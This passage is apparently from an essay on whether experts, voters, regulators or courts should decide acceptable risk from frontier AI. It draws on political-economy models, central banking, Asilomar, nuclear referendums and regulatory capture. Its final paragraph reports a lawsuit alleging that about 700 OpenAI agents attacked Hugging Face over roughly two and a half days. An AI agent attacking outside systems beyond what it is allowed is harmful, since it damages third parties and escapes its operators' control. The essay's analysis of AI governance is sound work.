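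A capability threshold still contains an implicit decision about acceptable risk. Suppose a company will release a model that gives would-be bomb-makers slight help but hold back one that gives them "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in the frameworks. The company has then decided how much of an increase in the chance of an attack it will accept, even if it never writes down a number. Most frameworks don't say how much uplift is meaningful.

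Some companies have at least put numbers on the harm. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve frameworks documented how the company had set its risk tolerance, and almost all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it.

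Definitions can matter as much as numbers. Cairns's *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem* examines how the World Health Organization (WHO) handled swine flu in 2009. In 2003 the WHO had described an influenza pandemic as involving "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009 it dropped that phrase, and in June it declared swine flu a pandemic, which signalled to governments worldwide that they should activate their emergency plans. The illness turned out to be mild overall. The WHO said it had changed only a description and had never had a formal definition, but governments had written their plans with the old wording in mind. The WHO's director-general had taken advice from a committee of 15 experts that met in private, so outsiders don't know whose values shaped the decision.

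An AI regulator could do the same thing with a word such as "dangerous". If it started counting a model as dangerous only when the model could complete an entire attack without human help, several models might no longer count as dangerous, even though the models themselves had not changed.

### Compared with what?

Companies increasingly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, instead of the total, or absolute, risk. For example, if anyone can find the recipe for a poison in a library, a model that repeats it adds little danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this approach generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure.

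How much risk a new model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that with the technology of 2023, the yearly probability of a certain biological attack was 1 in 100,000. Models already on the market have raised it to 10 in 100,000, and a new model would raise it to 11. With the new model, an attack would be eleven times as likely as it was in 2023, but only 10% more likely than it is now. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used.

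If companies' rules allow each new model to be slightly riskier than the last, risk can keep growing without any company breaking its own rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and each release may raise it by up to 20%. After ten releases, it could be about 1 in 1,600. Other industries have used stricter comparisons. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one, so the risk isn't supposed to rise.

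According to GovAI, several safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This may well be true, and a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But the argument depends on the disputed moral view that a company is responsible only for the difference it makes.

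*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risks. The post argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. But it can be smaller. If five companies each had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 97%. Without one of them it would still be about 94%, so each company could truthfully report that it added only about three percentage points. The post's broader complaint still holds, because a public that cared about the catastrophe would want to know the total was 97%.

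Human performance is another common baseline. A company might argue that its model is safe enough to run part of a power grid because it makes fewer mistakes than the average operator. Khlaaf and West reject this standard for safety-critical systems, arguing that AI failures differ from human ones and are hard to predict. For example, a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake at the same time, which is unlikely with a thousand human operators.

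### How many tests are enough?

Even a well-defined test needs a standard of proof. Suppose a rule allows a safeguard to fail no more than 5% of the time. A safeguard that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, and about a 1% chance of passing 90. A regulator who wants 95% confidence should demand 59 straight passes, and one who wants 99% confidence should demand 90. Statistics gives the number of tests for each level of confidence, but the regulator has to choose the level on other grounds. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

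Someone must also decide who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, a model stays off the market if the company has to prove that it is safe, but can be released if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises erring on the side of safety when data are limited and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". That advice is sensible for anyone who thinks that a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, but a patient waiting for a drug that the model might discover could reasonably disagree.

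METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low" but still found the company's report inadequate. The standard of proof helps to explain this. Evidence can be strong enough to make low risk the best guess without being strong enough to confidently rule out a higher risk, and which standard to require depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### Should experts just report the range?

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept much of this and still want to separate the experts' role from the decision-makers'. The experts in the invented case could report that their estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, explain why they disagree and let others decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anyone could then choose how much weight to give mass death, much as Jeffrey's doctor and vet apply their own cut-offs. They couldn't do that if the panel announced only that the model was "safe".

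Reporting a range is clearly better than announcing a verdict, but whoever receives the range still has to reduce it to one number to compare with the limit. Suppose the voters have decided that mass death counts ten times more heavily, so the release breaks even at 1 in 2,000. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates is 1 in 1,980, just above the limit, so the release fails. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for estimates that differ by large factors, is 1 in 10,000, so the release passes easily. Few ministers know that both averages exist, and if they ask the experts which to use, the experts will decide whether the release passes.

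The ministers could also ignore averages and act on the highest estimate. This resembles the minimax rule that Jeffrey discusses, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. He called it a counsel of extreme pessimism if used as a general policy. He thought it was right in some conditions but knew of no satisfactory account of what they were.

Experts have to interpret evidence as well as report it. Douglas says it would be a disaster to have people who know far less than climatologists interpret the world's temperature records, and the same is surely true of 200 transcripts from an AI safety test. Experts also have to decide how wide to make the range they report. A range meant to include the truth 99% of the time will be wider than one meant to include it 90% of the time, so its upper end will be more alarming.

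Experts can limit their influence by showing how much their choices affect the results. The evaluators could publish both the 2% and the 10% figures and let other people read the doubtful transcripts. The panel could present both averages and say which verdict each one leads to. It could also commit to its methods before seeing the results, so that nobody could choose an average to get a particular answer. The estimates would still depend on value judgments, but those judgments would be easier to find and argue about.

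Cairns suggests another reason not to worry about every judgment. Legislators define an offence and judges decide whether the evidence proves that someone committed it, and we don't usually think the public must vote on each case. Similarly, if the public had a say in what counts as a pandemic, scientists could decide whether an outbreak met the definition without consulting the public again. For AI, the public might help define a dangerous model and leave evaluators to label the transcripts.

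The analogy with courts works well if the definition is precise and the evidence is good. It works less well for the probability of a catastrophe, where experts' estimates differ a hundredfold and how a panel averages them can matter as much as which threshold the public chooses. AI evaluators also don't yet have a standard of proof that everyone knows in advance, as courts do with "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials.

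### What both sides have to give up

Inductive risk weakens the case for letting experts choose the threshold of acceptable risk, though it leaves their claim to estimate risk largely intact. An epistemic democrat may believe that there is a correct weight to give mass death and that some people are better than others at finding it, but nobody has shown that AI researchers are those people. The legislature would also have to identify the better judges without knowing the correct weight itself.

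Experts can still help other people choose a threshold. Suppose a voter would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the accident from any one model. An expert could point out that 20 such models, if their risks were independent, would together create about an 18% chance of at least one accident over ten years. The voter might then want a stricter limit, because she hadn't thought about the total. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies' frameworks also tend to judge each risk separately and seldom explain how to combine them. Correcting an oversight like this helps the voter apply her own values and doesn't replace them with the expert's.

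The argument is also a problem for choice democrats such as Horn, who would have experts supply the facts and voters decide how to respond. If the facts already contain value judgments, voters control less than this division suggests. They could give the experts more detailed instructions, such as how much confidence to require and whether to count deaths abroad, but they could not anticipate every ambiguous transcript. And if they gave their instructions after seeing the results, they could pick whichever standard produced the answer they wanted.

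A choice democrat therefore has to care about which errors the experts most want to avoid, as well as how competent they are. If the public most fears missing a danger and the evaluators most fear raising a false alarm, voters could set the limit they wanted and still get a release they would have blocked.

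## When does insulating a decision from voters produce better results?

An expert who knows more than voters but wants something different may serve them worse than they would serve themselves. Insulating her from elections lets her make unpopular decisions without being voted out, whether those decisions are right or wrong.

### The politician and the judge

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, built a simple model to work out when the gain from insulating a decision from voters outweighs the loss. A government must make two decisions, one after the other. Each has two options, and the right one is the one voters would choose if they knew all the facts. The option voters lean towards is right with probability *p*. Officials always know which option is right, but an official shares the voters' interests only with probability *s*. Otherwise she prefers the wrong option.

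A "judge", who could equally be a regulator, makes both decisions without facing an election. A "politician" makes the first decision and then runs for re-election against someone from the same pool of candidates. If she values staying in office more than getting her way on the first decision, she panders, meaning she picks the popular option whatever she knows. After the election, she no longer needs to please voters, so she does what she wants.

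Suppose voters are right 60% of the time and can't find out before the election whether the first decision was right. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Formula | Officials share voters' interests 70% of the time | Officials share them 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voters, by referendum** | 2*p* | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| **Judge** | 2*s* | 1.40 | 1.10 |
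| **Politician who panders** | *p* + *s* | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| **Politician who follows her own view** | *s* × [1 + *s* + 2*p*(1 − *s*)] | 1.44 | 1.15 |

The judge beats the referendum at 70%. At 55%, the referendum comes first and the judge last, even though the judge still always knows the right answer and the voters are wrong 40% of the time.

The politician who follows her own view beats the judge in both columns because elections also select officials. When 70% of officials share the voters' interests, she picks the popular option 54% of the time. Of the officials who pick it, 78% share the voters' interests, compared with 61% of those who pick the unpopular option. Voters therefore re-elect officials who made the popular choice and replace the others with newcomers, 70% of whom share their interests. This raises the chance that the second decision is right from 70% to about 74%. The test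 is crude, because in 28% of cases voters remove an official who shared their interests and made the right decision.

The judge is the best of these choices only if politicians would otherwise pander and officials are more likely to share voters' interests than voters are to be right.

Feedback can change the ranking again. If voters are likely enough to discover the truth before the election, and a politician values office enough, she will make the right first decision in order to keep her job, even if she disagrees with them. The expected number of right decisions rises to 1 + *s*, which is 1.70 in the first column and 1.55 in the second, higher than any value in the table. If voters have a 50% chance of finding out, she must value staying in office more than twice as much as getting her way. If they have a 1% chance, she must value it more than 100 times as much.

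Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials do best when voters know little about an issue, information is expensive and feedback is slow. Expensive information matters because a politician who plans to pander only needs to know what voters want, and so has little reason to pay for a scientific study. They also find a case for unaccountable officials where a majority may badly hurt a minority. Suppose that 80% of the policies a majority wants each do 10 units of net good, and the other 20% each do 50 units of net harm. If the majority always gets its way, the average is a net loss of 2 units per policy. An official who approved only the beneficial policies would achieve an average gain of 8, although a real official might favour one of the groups.

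Two of their other conclusions are arguments against insulation. They would give unaccountable officials less discretion than elected ones. They would also leave the most important decisions to politicians or voters, partly because an official who cares about her legacy is less tempted to pander on a decision such as whether to go to war.

### Talent, effort and splitting the cake

Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* asks which of the two will work harder, leaving aside the worry that officials may want the wrong thing. In the model, results depend on an official's talent, effort and luck, and nobody can observe these separately. A politician needs results just good enough to win the next election. A top bureaucrat, such as the head of a central bank, wants to look as talented as possible to other professionals, so better results always help her.

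Let *T* be the variance of talent among possible officials and *L* the variance of luck. If both jobs offer equal rewards and the cost of effort is half its square, then:

bureaucrat's effort = *T* / (*T* + *L*)

politician's effort = 1 / √(2π(*T* + *L*))

On a simple task, almost everyone is equally able, so *T* is small. If *T* is 0.1 and *L* is 1, the politician's effort is 0.38 and the bureaucrat's is only 0.09, because good results would be weak evidence of the bureaucrat's talent. On a difficult task with *T* at 4, the bureaucrat's effort rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18, because the election now depends more on the politician's talent and less on her effort. If luck also matters much more, with *L* at 16, the bureaucrat's effort drops to 0.20 and the politician's to 0.09. Bad measurement reduces the effort of both, so it isn't in itself a reason to prefer either.

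Dividing benefits raises a different problem. Suppose a cake has to be shared among three voters. A politician who needs a majority can give half each to two of them and nothing to the third. Alesina and Tabellini think voters who didn't yet know whether they would be left out should prefer a bureaucrat, if they could instruct her to divide the cake fairly and trust her to do it. They cite research on India, where a non-political commission divided money among the states more fairly than one made up of politicians. If voters can't specify what is fair, a bureaucrat's division may be completely arbitrary, whereas the politician is at least sure to give something to two of the three.

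In *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, a companion paper that considers several tasks, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) favour politicians when nobody is sure what society wants and flexibility is valuable, or when the losers from a policy need compensation. They favour bureaucrats when politicians would be too short-sighted or when vested interests have a lot at stake.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wants delegation to be legitimate as well as effective. In the Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise alone can't justify insulating decisions from voters, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. He thinks the better reason is that politicians sometimes can't keep their promises.

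Inflation is the standard example. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and workers and employers agree on wages on that basis. The government can then create some extra jobs before an election by letting inflation rise to 4%, because this lowers the real cost of wages. But people learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance. The country ends up with 4% inflation and no extra jobs. A central banker who doesn't need votes and wants a reputation for stable prices can make the original promise believable.

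The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, lists five conditions for delegating power to unelected experts. The goal must be clear and possible for outsiders to monitor, and it must have steady support across political parties. Politicians must have trouble keeping their commitment to it. The experts must have tools that people confidently expect to work. Finally, pursuing the goal must not generally require big choices about who gains and loses, or shift the balance of political power.

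Few agencies pass this test. In a lecture with the same title as his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) complains that Congress gives American agencies vague goals. For example, it tells the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide how much safety is adequate. He contrasts financial stability, which nearly everyone wants, with environmental policy, on which Americans are deeply divided. He wants legislators to set a specific goal after public debate, and a committee whose members each have one vote to pursue it. A specific goal also makes it harder for a president to change policy by appointing friends.

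These conditions are stricter than those in the economic models. A regulator could make better decisions than politicians and still fail Tucker's test because citizens had never agreed on its goals.

### Central banks and inflation

Central banks come closest to meeting Tucker's conditions, and economists have studied them for decades. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. It found little evidence that political control affected economic growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to keep prices more stable without harming either.

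A comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. A country whose citizens hate inflation may both elect careful governments and create an independent central bank. Journals may also prefer studies that find an effect. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined the results of 59 studies to check for this bias. They found significant publication bias and, after allowing for it, a genuine effect of independence on inflation.

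It is less clear that protecting central bankers from politicians is what keeps inflation low. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* distinguishes three parts of independence: the isolation of a bank's board from politics, the bank's right to refuse to finance government deficits, and the priority it gives to stable prices. In industrial countries, the right to refuse seemed to account for most of the link with low inflation, and isolating the board had a negligible effect. Parkin's *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance* examines rule changes in 26 advanced economies between 1980 and 2011. Greater independence lowered inflation, but giving the bank an explicit inflation target was more effective and also made economic growth steadier. This supports Tucker's emphasis on a clear goal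 more than it supports insulation.

Politicians also find ways around the rules. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) rates the independence of each new governor in 317 central bank appointments across 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. Laws protecting central banks became much stronger, but appointments did not become more independent. Where banks had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to insulate governors were associated with more political appointments. Politicians seem to have cared more about who became governor once they could no longer set interest rates themselves.

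Ioannidou and colleagues also found that a moderately large increase in a central bank governor's independence (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.46 percentage point lower inflation rate. They warn that political appointments may not cause the higher inflation, because governments may be more likely to appoint allies when inflation and debt are already high.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) offers better causal evidence from one country. Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules to count more than 800 contacts with officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, between 1933 and 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton only 6. A president may contact the Federal Reserve only for information during a recession, so Drechsel focused on late 1971, when Nixon was pressing its chairman, Arthur Burns, to cut interest rates before the 1972 election.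 He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, applied for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. He found little sign that it increases economic growth, and no effect on unemployment.

Nixon's pressure is a good example of what Maskin and Tirole's model predicts when feedback is slow, since most of the inflation would arrive after the election. But the Federal Reserve was already formally independent, and that didn't help much when its chairman was a friend of the president and gave in.

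Larry Summers, who had favoured central bank independence and co-wrote the 1993 study, told Tucker in 2017 that independence "needs reconsideration", because low inflation had become a bigger problem than high inflation and central banks were making more political choices. Tucker replies that elected politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008, partly because low interest rates are unpopular with savers, who often vote.

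### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the 1970s, molecular biologists had to decide whether a new technology was too dangerous to use, a decision central banks rarely face. They had learned to move genes between organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause the experiments that worried them most.

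About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab, and that a few experiments should not go ahead at all. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued detailed rules for its grant-holders in June 1976.

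The scientists had a clear interest in the outcome because they wanted to do the research. They also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off their agenda. But they had stopped their own experiments before anyone forced them to.

That summer, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments. The city appointed a review board of eight residents who didn't work in the field, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. They questioned scientists on both sides and had them cross-examine each other in a debate. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the national rules, with extra safeguards that would also cover privately funded work. The council enacted the recommendations a month later.

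The scientists and the residents reached such similar conclusions that we can't tell from this episode which group decides better. But it is evidence against the fear that laypeople will ban whatever they don't understand. The residents' review delayed the research by about seven months, which was a small drawback if it reassured the city, and many biotechnology companies later came to Cambridge.

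No known epidemic has come from this research. That could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never great. Experiments pointed towards the second explanation. Government scientists put the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1978.

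Both groups had advantages that decision-makers on frontier AI may lack. They could test one of their main fears on mice within a few years, and they faced little commercial pressure because the recombinant DNA industry barely existed in 1975.

### Nuclear regulators and referendums

Nuclear power has had strong commercial backing from the start, and both regulators and voters have made important decisions about it. The comparison between the two is imperfect because a regulator decides whether a particular reactor is safe enough to run, while a referendum usually decides whether a country should have reactors at all.

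Austrians voted in November 1978 on whether to open a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him more than against the plant. Swedes voted on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on their ballot would eventually end nuclear power, so nobody could vote to expand it. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out but later dropped it, and six reactors are still running.

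Major accidents seem to have influenced some votes. Italians turned against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, about 94% of Italians who voted rejected a plan to bring nuclear power back. But voters don't always choose the most cautious option. Californians rejected strict limits on nuclear plants by about two to one in 1976. In 2016, 54% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to close the country's reactors early, and the next year 58% approved a law that banned new reactors but let existing ones keep running.

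The votes against nuclear power may have been mistakes. Coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so replacing nuclear plants with coal kills people. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's retreat from nuclear power was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. But elected politicians made that decision without a referendum. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, then reversed its policy within months of Fukushima, when public opposition was intense. That looks like pandering, although Merkel may sincerely have changed her mind. Even someone who knew the death rates might prefer steady harm from pollution to a small chance of having to abandon a region.

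Regulators have made serious mistakes too. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress broke it up largely because those jobs conflicted. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry. In 2008 the company that ran the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company didn't strengthen the plant in time, and the regulator didn't require it to. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

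A regulator insulated from voters can still be influenced by the companies it regulates. Japanese voters had very little direct control over the safety agency, but the industry had a good deal of influence over it.

### Who captures whom?

Economists say that an industry has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because companies know more about their products than anyone else, can offer officials well-paid jobs, and care far more than most voters about each technical rule. American aviation has a demanding safety target, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

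Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, uses a similar worry to defend elections. He thinks epistemic democrats are wrong to try to prove that voters are wise, because there is strong evidence that voters are ignorant, and a sufficiently well-designed system of expert rule could copy whatever wisdom crowds have. In his view, elections and universal suffrage are valuable because they deny power to elites. Even ignorant voters can make it harder for a ruling group to entrench itself. If nine AI experts could choose their own successors and decide who counted as an expert, nobody could remove them when their judgement went wrong or they began to favour their former employers.

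The argument is a reason to keep experts removable and to be suspicious of anyone who wants to choose them. It doesn't rule out all expert bodies, and Bagg says that successful democracies rely on some.

Alesina and Tabellini seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They recommend bureaucrats for decisions in which vested interests have a lot at stake, because bureaucrats don't have to raise money for campaigns and want other professionals to respect them. This is reassuring only if those professionals are independent. An AI regulator's most respected colleagues, and her most likely future employers, may well work for the companies she regulates. Her desire to impress them could make her more lenient.

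Elections offer the industry another way to gain influence. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta prepared to spend about $65 million on state elections. In February 2026, before most of the year's campaigning had begun, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

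The money came from both sides of the argument, and it doesn't prove that the companies bought the results. But voters may not know that an election is partly about AI. Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Bores over work that his former employer, Palantir, had done for the immigration authorities. A voter persuaded by it would have helped to punish him for an AI law she might have supported. Other politicians could still conclude that regulating AI is dangerous for their careers.

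Maskin and Tirole, in *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, describe a related problem in which elected officials spend public money on particular interest groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. This makes deficits larger if voters can't see the effect on the budget, but voters who can see it may push officials towards restraint. A weak safety rule could work in the same way, because AI companies would notice the favour immediately while most voters would never hear of the rule.

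A regulator who has a fixed salary, can't work in the industry for several years after leaving and must publish her reasons may resist companies' influence better than a legislator who needs campaign money. But a regulator who depends on companies for evidence and plans to work for one of them may be easier to influence than a whole electorate.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Slow feedback is the best argument for insulating decisions about frontier AI from voters. Suppose a president approves the release in the invented case, and the highest estimate of the risk, 1 in 1,000 a year, is correct. The chance of the accident happening within four years is only about 0.4%. If the accident were the only way for voters to discover that she was wrong, the next election would give her a reason to choose correctly only if she valued office about 250 times as much as getting her way. She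 would be more likely to do what was popular, or what she wanted anyway.

Limits on AI risk also face a commitment problem like the one with inflation. Suppose Congress bans any model with an annual risk above 1 in 10,000. A company then spends $10 billion training one that exceeds the limit, and warns that a Chinese rival will release something similar within months. Politicians who sincerely supported the ban may now give in. A company that expects this has less reason to build a safer model. A regulator who doesn't need votes or donations could make the ban more believable.

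But a few years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence of how well the regulator had done its job, so the concern for reputation that makes Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat work hard would nearly disappear. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that delegation to independent bodies works because those who delegate can monitor them, assess their performance and take their power back. Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with the inflation rate, but there is no monthly figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

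Maskin and Tirole's model also overstates the case for experts here, because it assumes that officials know the right answer. Suppose an AI regulator correctly identifies the better option only 80% of the time and, as before, has a 70% chance of sharing the voters' interests. If she shares them, she is right 80% of the time. If she doesn't, she picks the option she thinks is worse for voters and is right by accident 20% of the time. Overall she is right 62% of the time, barely more often than voters who are right 60% of the time. If her accuracy fell to 75%, she would do no better than those voters. Nobody knows the real figures, but experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold can't assume that their accuracy is above 75%.

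The model's conclusion that politicians or voters should make the most important decisions doesn't settle the matter either. When an elected official doesn't pander, her advantage is that voters can replace her before the second decision. Replacing her after an accident that killed a million people wouldn't undo the deaths, so this advantage is smaller when the first decision matters far more than the second.

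Tucker's conditions are also hard to meet. Americans broadly agree that AI companies should meet independent safety standards, but they haven't agreed on a limit. An instruction to prevent "unacceptable" risk would be too vague for Tucker, and it might not survive a legal challenge. According to Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, American law requires Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major significance. Blocking a release also affects who gets the $50 billion, which companies survive and who bears the danger. Tucker wants elected politicians to make such big choices about winners and losers.

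Insulation suits narrower tasks better. Congress could require a company to shut down a model within an hour of learning that it had broken into an outside system, and let an official protected from dismissal enforce the rule. The goal would be clear, most people would support it, and anyone could later check whether the official had acted in time. Tucker recommends deciding before an emergency how far such powers extend, so that officials don't have to invent them during a disaster. In the United States, though, *Trump v. Slaughter* probably means the president could dismiss the official at will.

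Insulated experts can also help without deciding anything. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluation boards, such as the office that audits the American government for Congress. These boards publish reports on elected officials' performance but do not share their power. Maskin and Tirole suggest that board members should not be elected, because they too might pander. An AI evaluation board could publish how often safeguards failed, how many serious incidents occurred and whether officials had ignored warnings. If its reports raised voters' chance of discovering a bad decision before the next election from 0.4% to 50%, a president would need to value office only about twice as much as getting her way, rather than 250 times as much, to be deterred. The reports would do less to discourage a release whose danger had not shown up in tests or smaller incidents.

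## What part should courts play?

The president can probably dismiss most American regulators at will, but not federal judges, who serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Anyone who wants to insulate decisions about AI risk from voters might therefore consider giving those decisions to a court. Whether judges have a good claim to make these decisions depends partly on what kind of question AI risk is.

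### Sports centres and executions

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a question choice-sensitive if its right answer depends essentially on how preferences are distributed in the community. In an example that Horn discusses, a town must choose between a new road and a new sports centre. If most residents prefer the sports centre, that is a good reason to build it, and a vote is a good way to find out which they prefer. Whether to execute murderers or try to rehabilitate them is choice-insensitive, because if executions are unjust, they are still unjust when 80% of voters support them.

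Dworkin thought courts were better suited than voters to choice-insensitive questions. The right answers to these questions don't depend on what people want, so finding out what people want through a vote doesn't help to answer them. Judges can concentrate on the arguments without worrying about the next election. Dworkin denied that giving courts these questions made a country less democratic. Hughes explains in *Judicial Democracy* that Dworkin thought democracy should treat all citizens with equal concern and respect, so a limit on majority rule can be democratic if it protects their equal status. Dworkin therefore resembles a choice democrat on choice-sensitive questions, such as whether to build a sports centre, and an epistemic democrat on choice-insensitive ones, such as whether to allow executions.

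AI risk has features of both. In the invented case, suppose 50 million people share the $50 billion equally, so each gets $1,000 a year. Suppose also that the accident would strike them at random, so each has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of dying in it at the highest estimate. Some people would take that gamble and others wouldn't, and neither group is making a moral mistake, so this looks like a choice-sensitive question.

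But a resident who votes against the gamble and loses faces the same danger as everyone who voted for it. She could lose her life, whereas losing a vote on a sports centre would only make her pay for a building she didn't want. If she has a right not to be killed for other people's benefit, it doesn't matter how many of them want the money. Her complaint is even stronger if the $50 billion goes to a few shareholders.

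A right against every risk of death would forbid almost everything, since drivers and airlines also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. So the right must apply only above some level of risk, or depend on how fairly people share the dangers and benefits. A court could enforce a maximum risk that anyone may impose on an unwilling person, and voters could choose any lower limit.

That division is appealing, but it might not stop the release, because the model's risk to each person would be within the British nuclear industry's limit. Rights usually protect individuals. The accident is alarming largely because it would kill so many people, but it is hard to say whose rights are violated by the number of deaths.

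### Should judges have the last word on rights?

Horn doubts that Dworkin's distinction makes much difference to voting. He argues that even when a question involves justice, people can have good reasons to hold an election on it and campaign for the result they want. He thinks equal protection and political rights follow from democracy itself, so a majority presumably couldn't put all the danger on one ethnic group. But he concedes that democracy doesn't require giving more say to the people closest to a policy's effects. If the accident could happen only in one province, the rest of the country could outvote its residents.

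Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, agrees that majorities can violate rights but objects to judicial review, courts' power to strike down laws. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he imagines a country with reasonably good elections and courts, where most people take rights seriously but disagree about what they are. He sees no reason to expect judges there to settle these disagreements better than legislators. Judges spend much of their time on precedents and the wording of old texts, while legislators can discuss the moral question directly. When judges disagree, they also decide by voting. Judicial review therefore replaces a majority of elected representatives with a majority of judges, whom most citizens had no part in choosing.

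Waldron's objection is strong when applied to the maximum acceptable risk. Reasonable people disagree about whether it should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and no constitution contains the answer. The objection is weaker for people whom the legislature doesn't represent, such as foreigners who might die in an AI accident. Judges don't represent them either, but might at least have to consider their arguments.

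Hughes defends courts differently, as another way for citizens to take part in government. A person can win in court with a good argument even without majority support. Legislators can ignore someone who is frightened of an AI model, especially when voters rank AI last among 13 issues, but a judge must rule on any valid case that person brings. Hughes accepts that money buys better lawyers, and would make cases easier to bring and give poor people public support in civil suits, which would matter a great deal to anyone suing OpenAI.

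This is a reason to hear the resident who refuses the gamble, but not necessarily to give judges the final decision. Hughes doesn't choose between strong judicial review and weaker forms. Britain's Human Rights Act is a weaker form: judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but Parliament can keep it anyway.

### California's case against OpenAI

Courts can strike down laws, but their most familiar role is deciding who is responsible for harm that has already happened. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform over roughly two and a half days.

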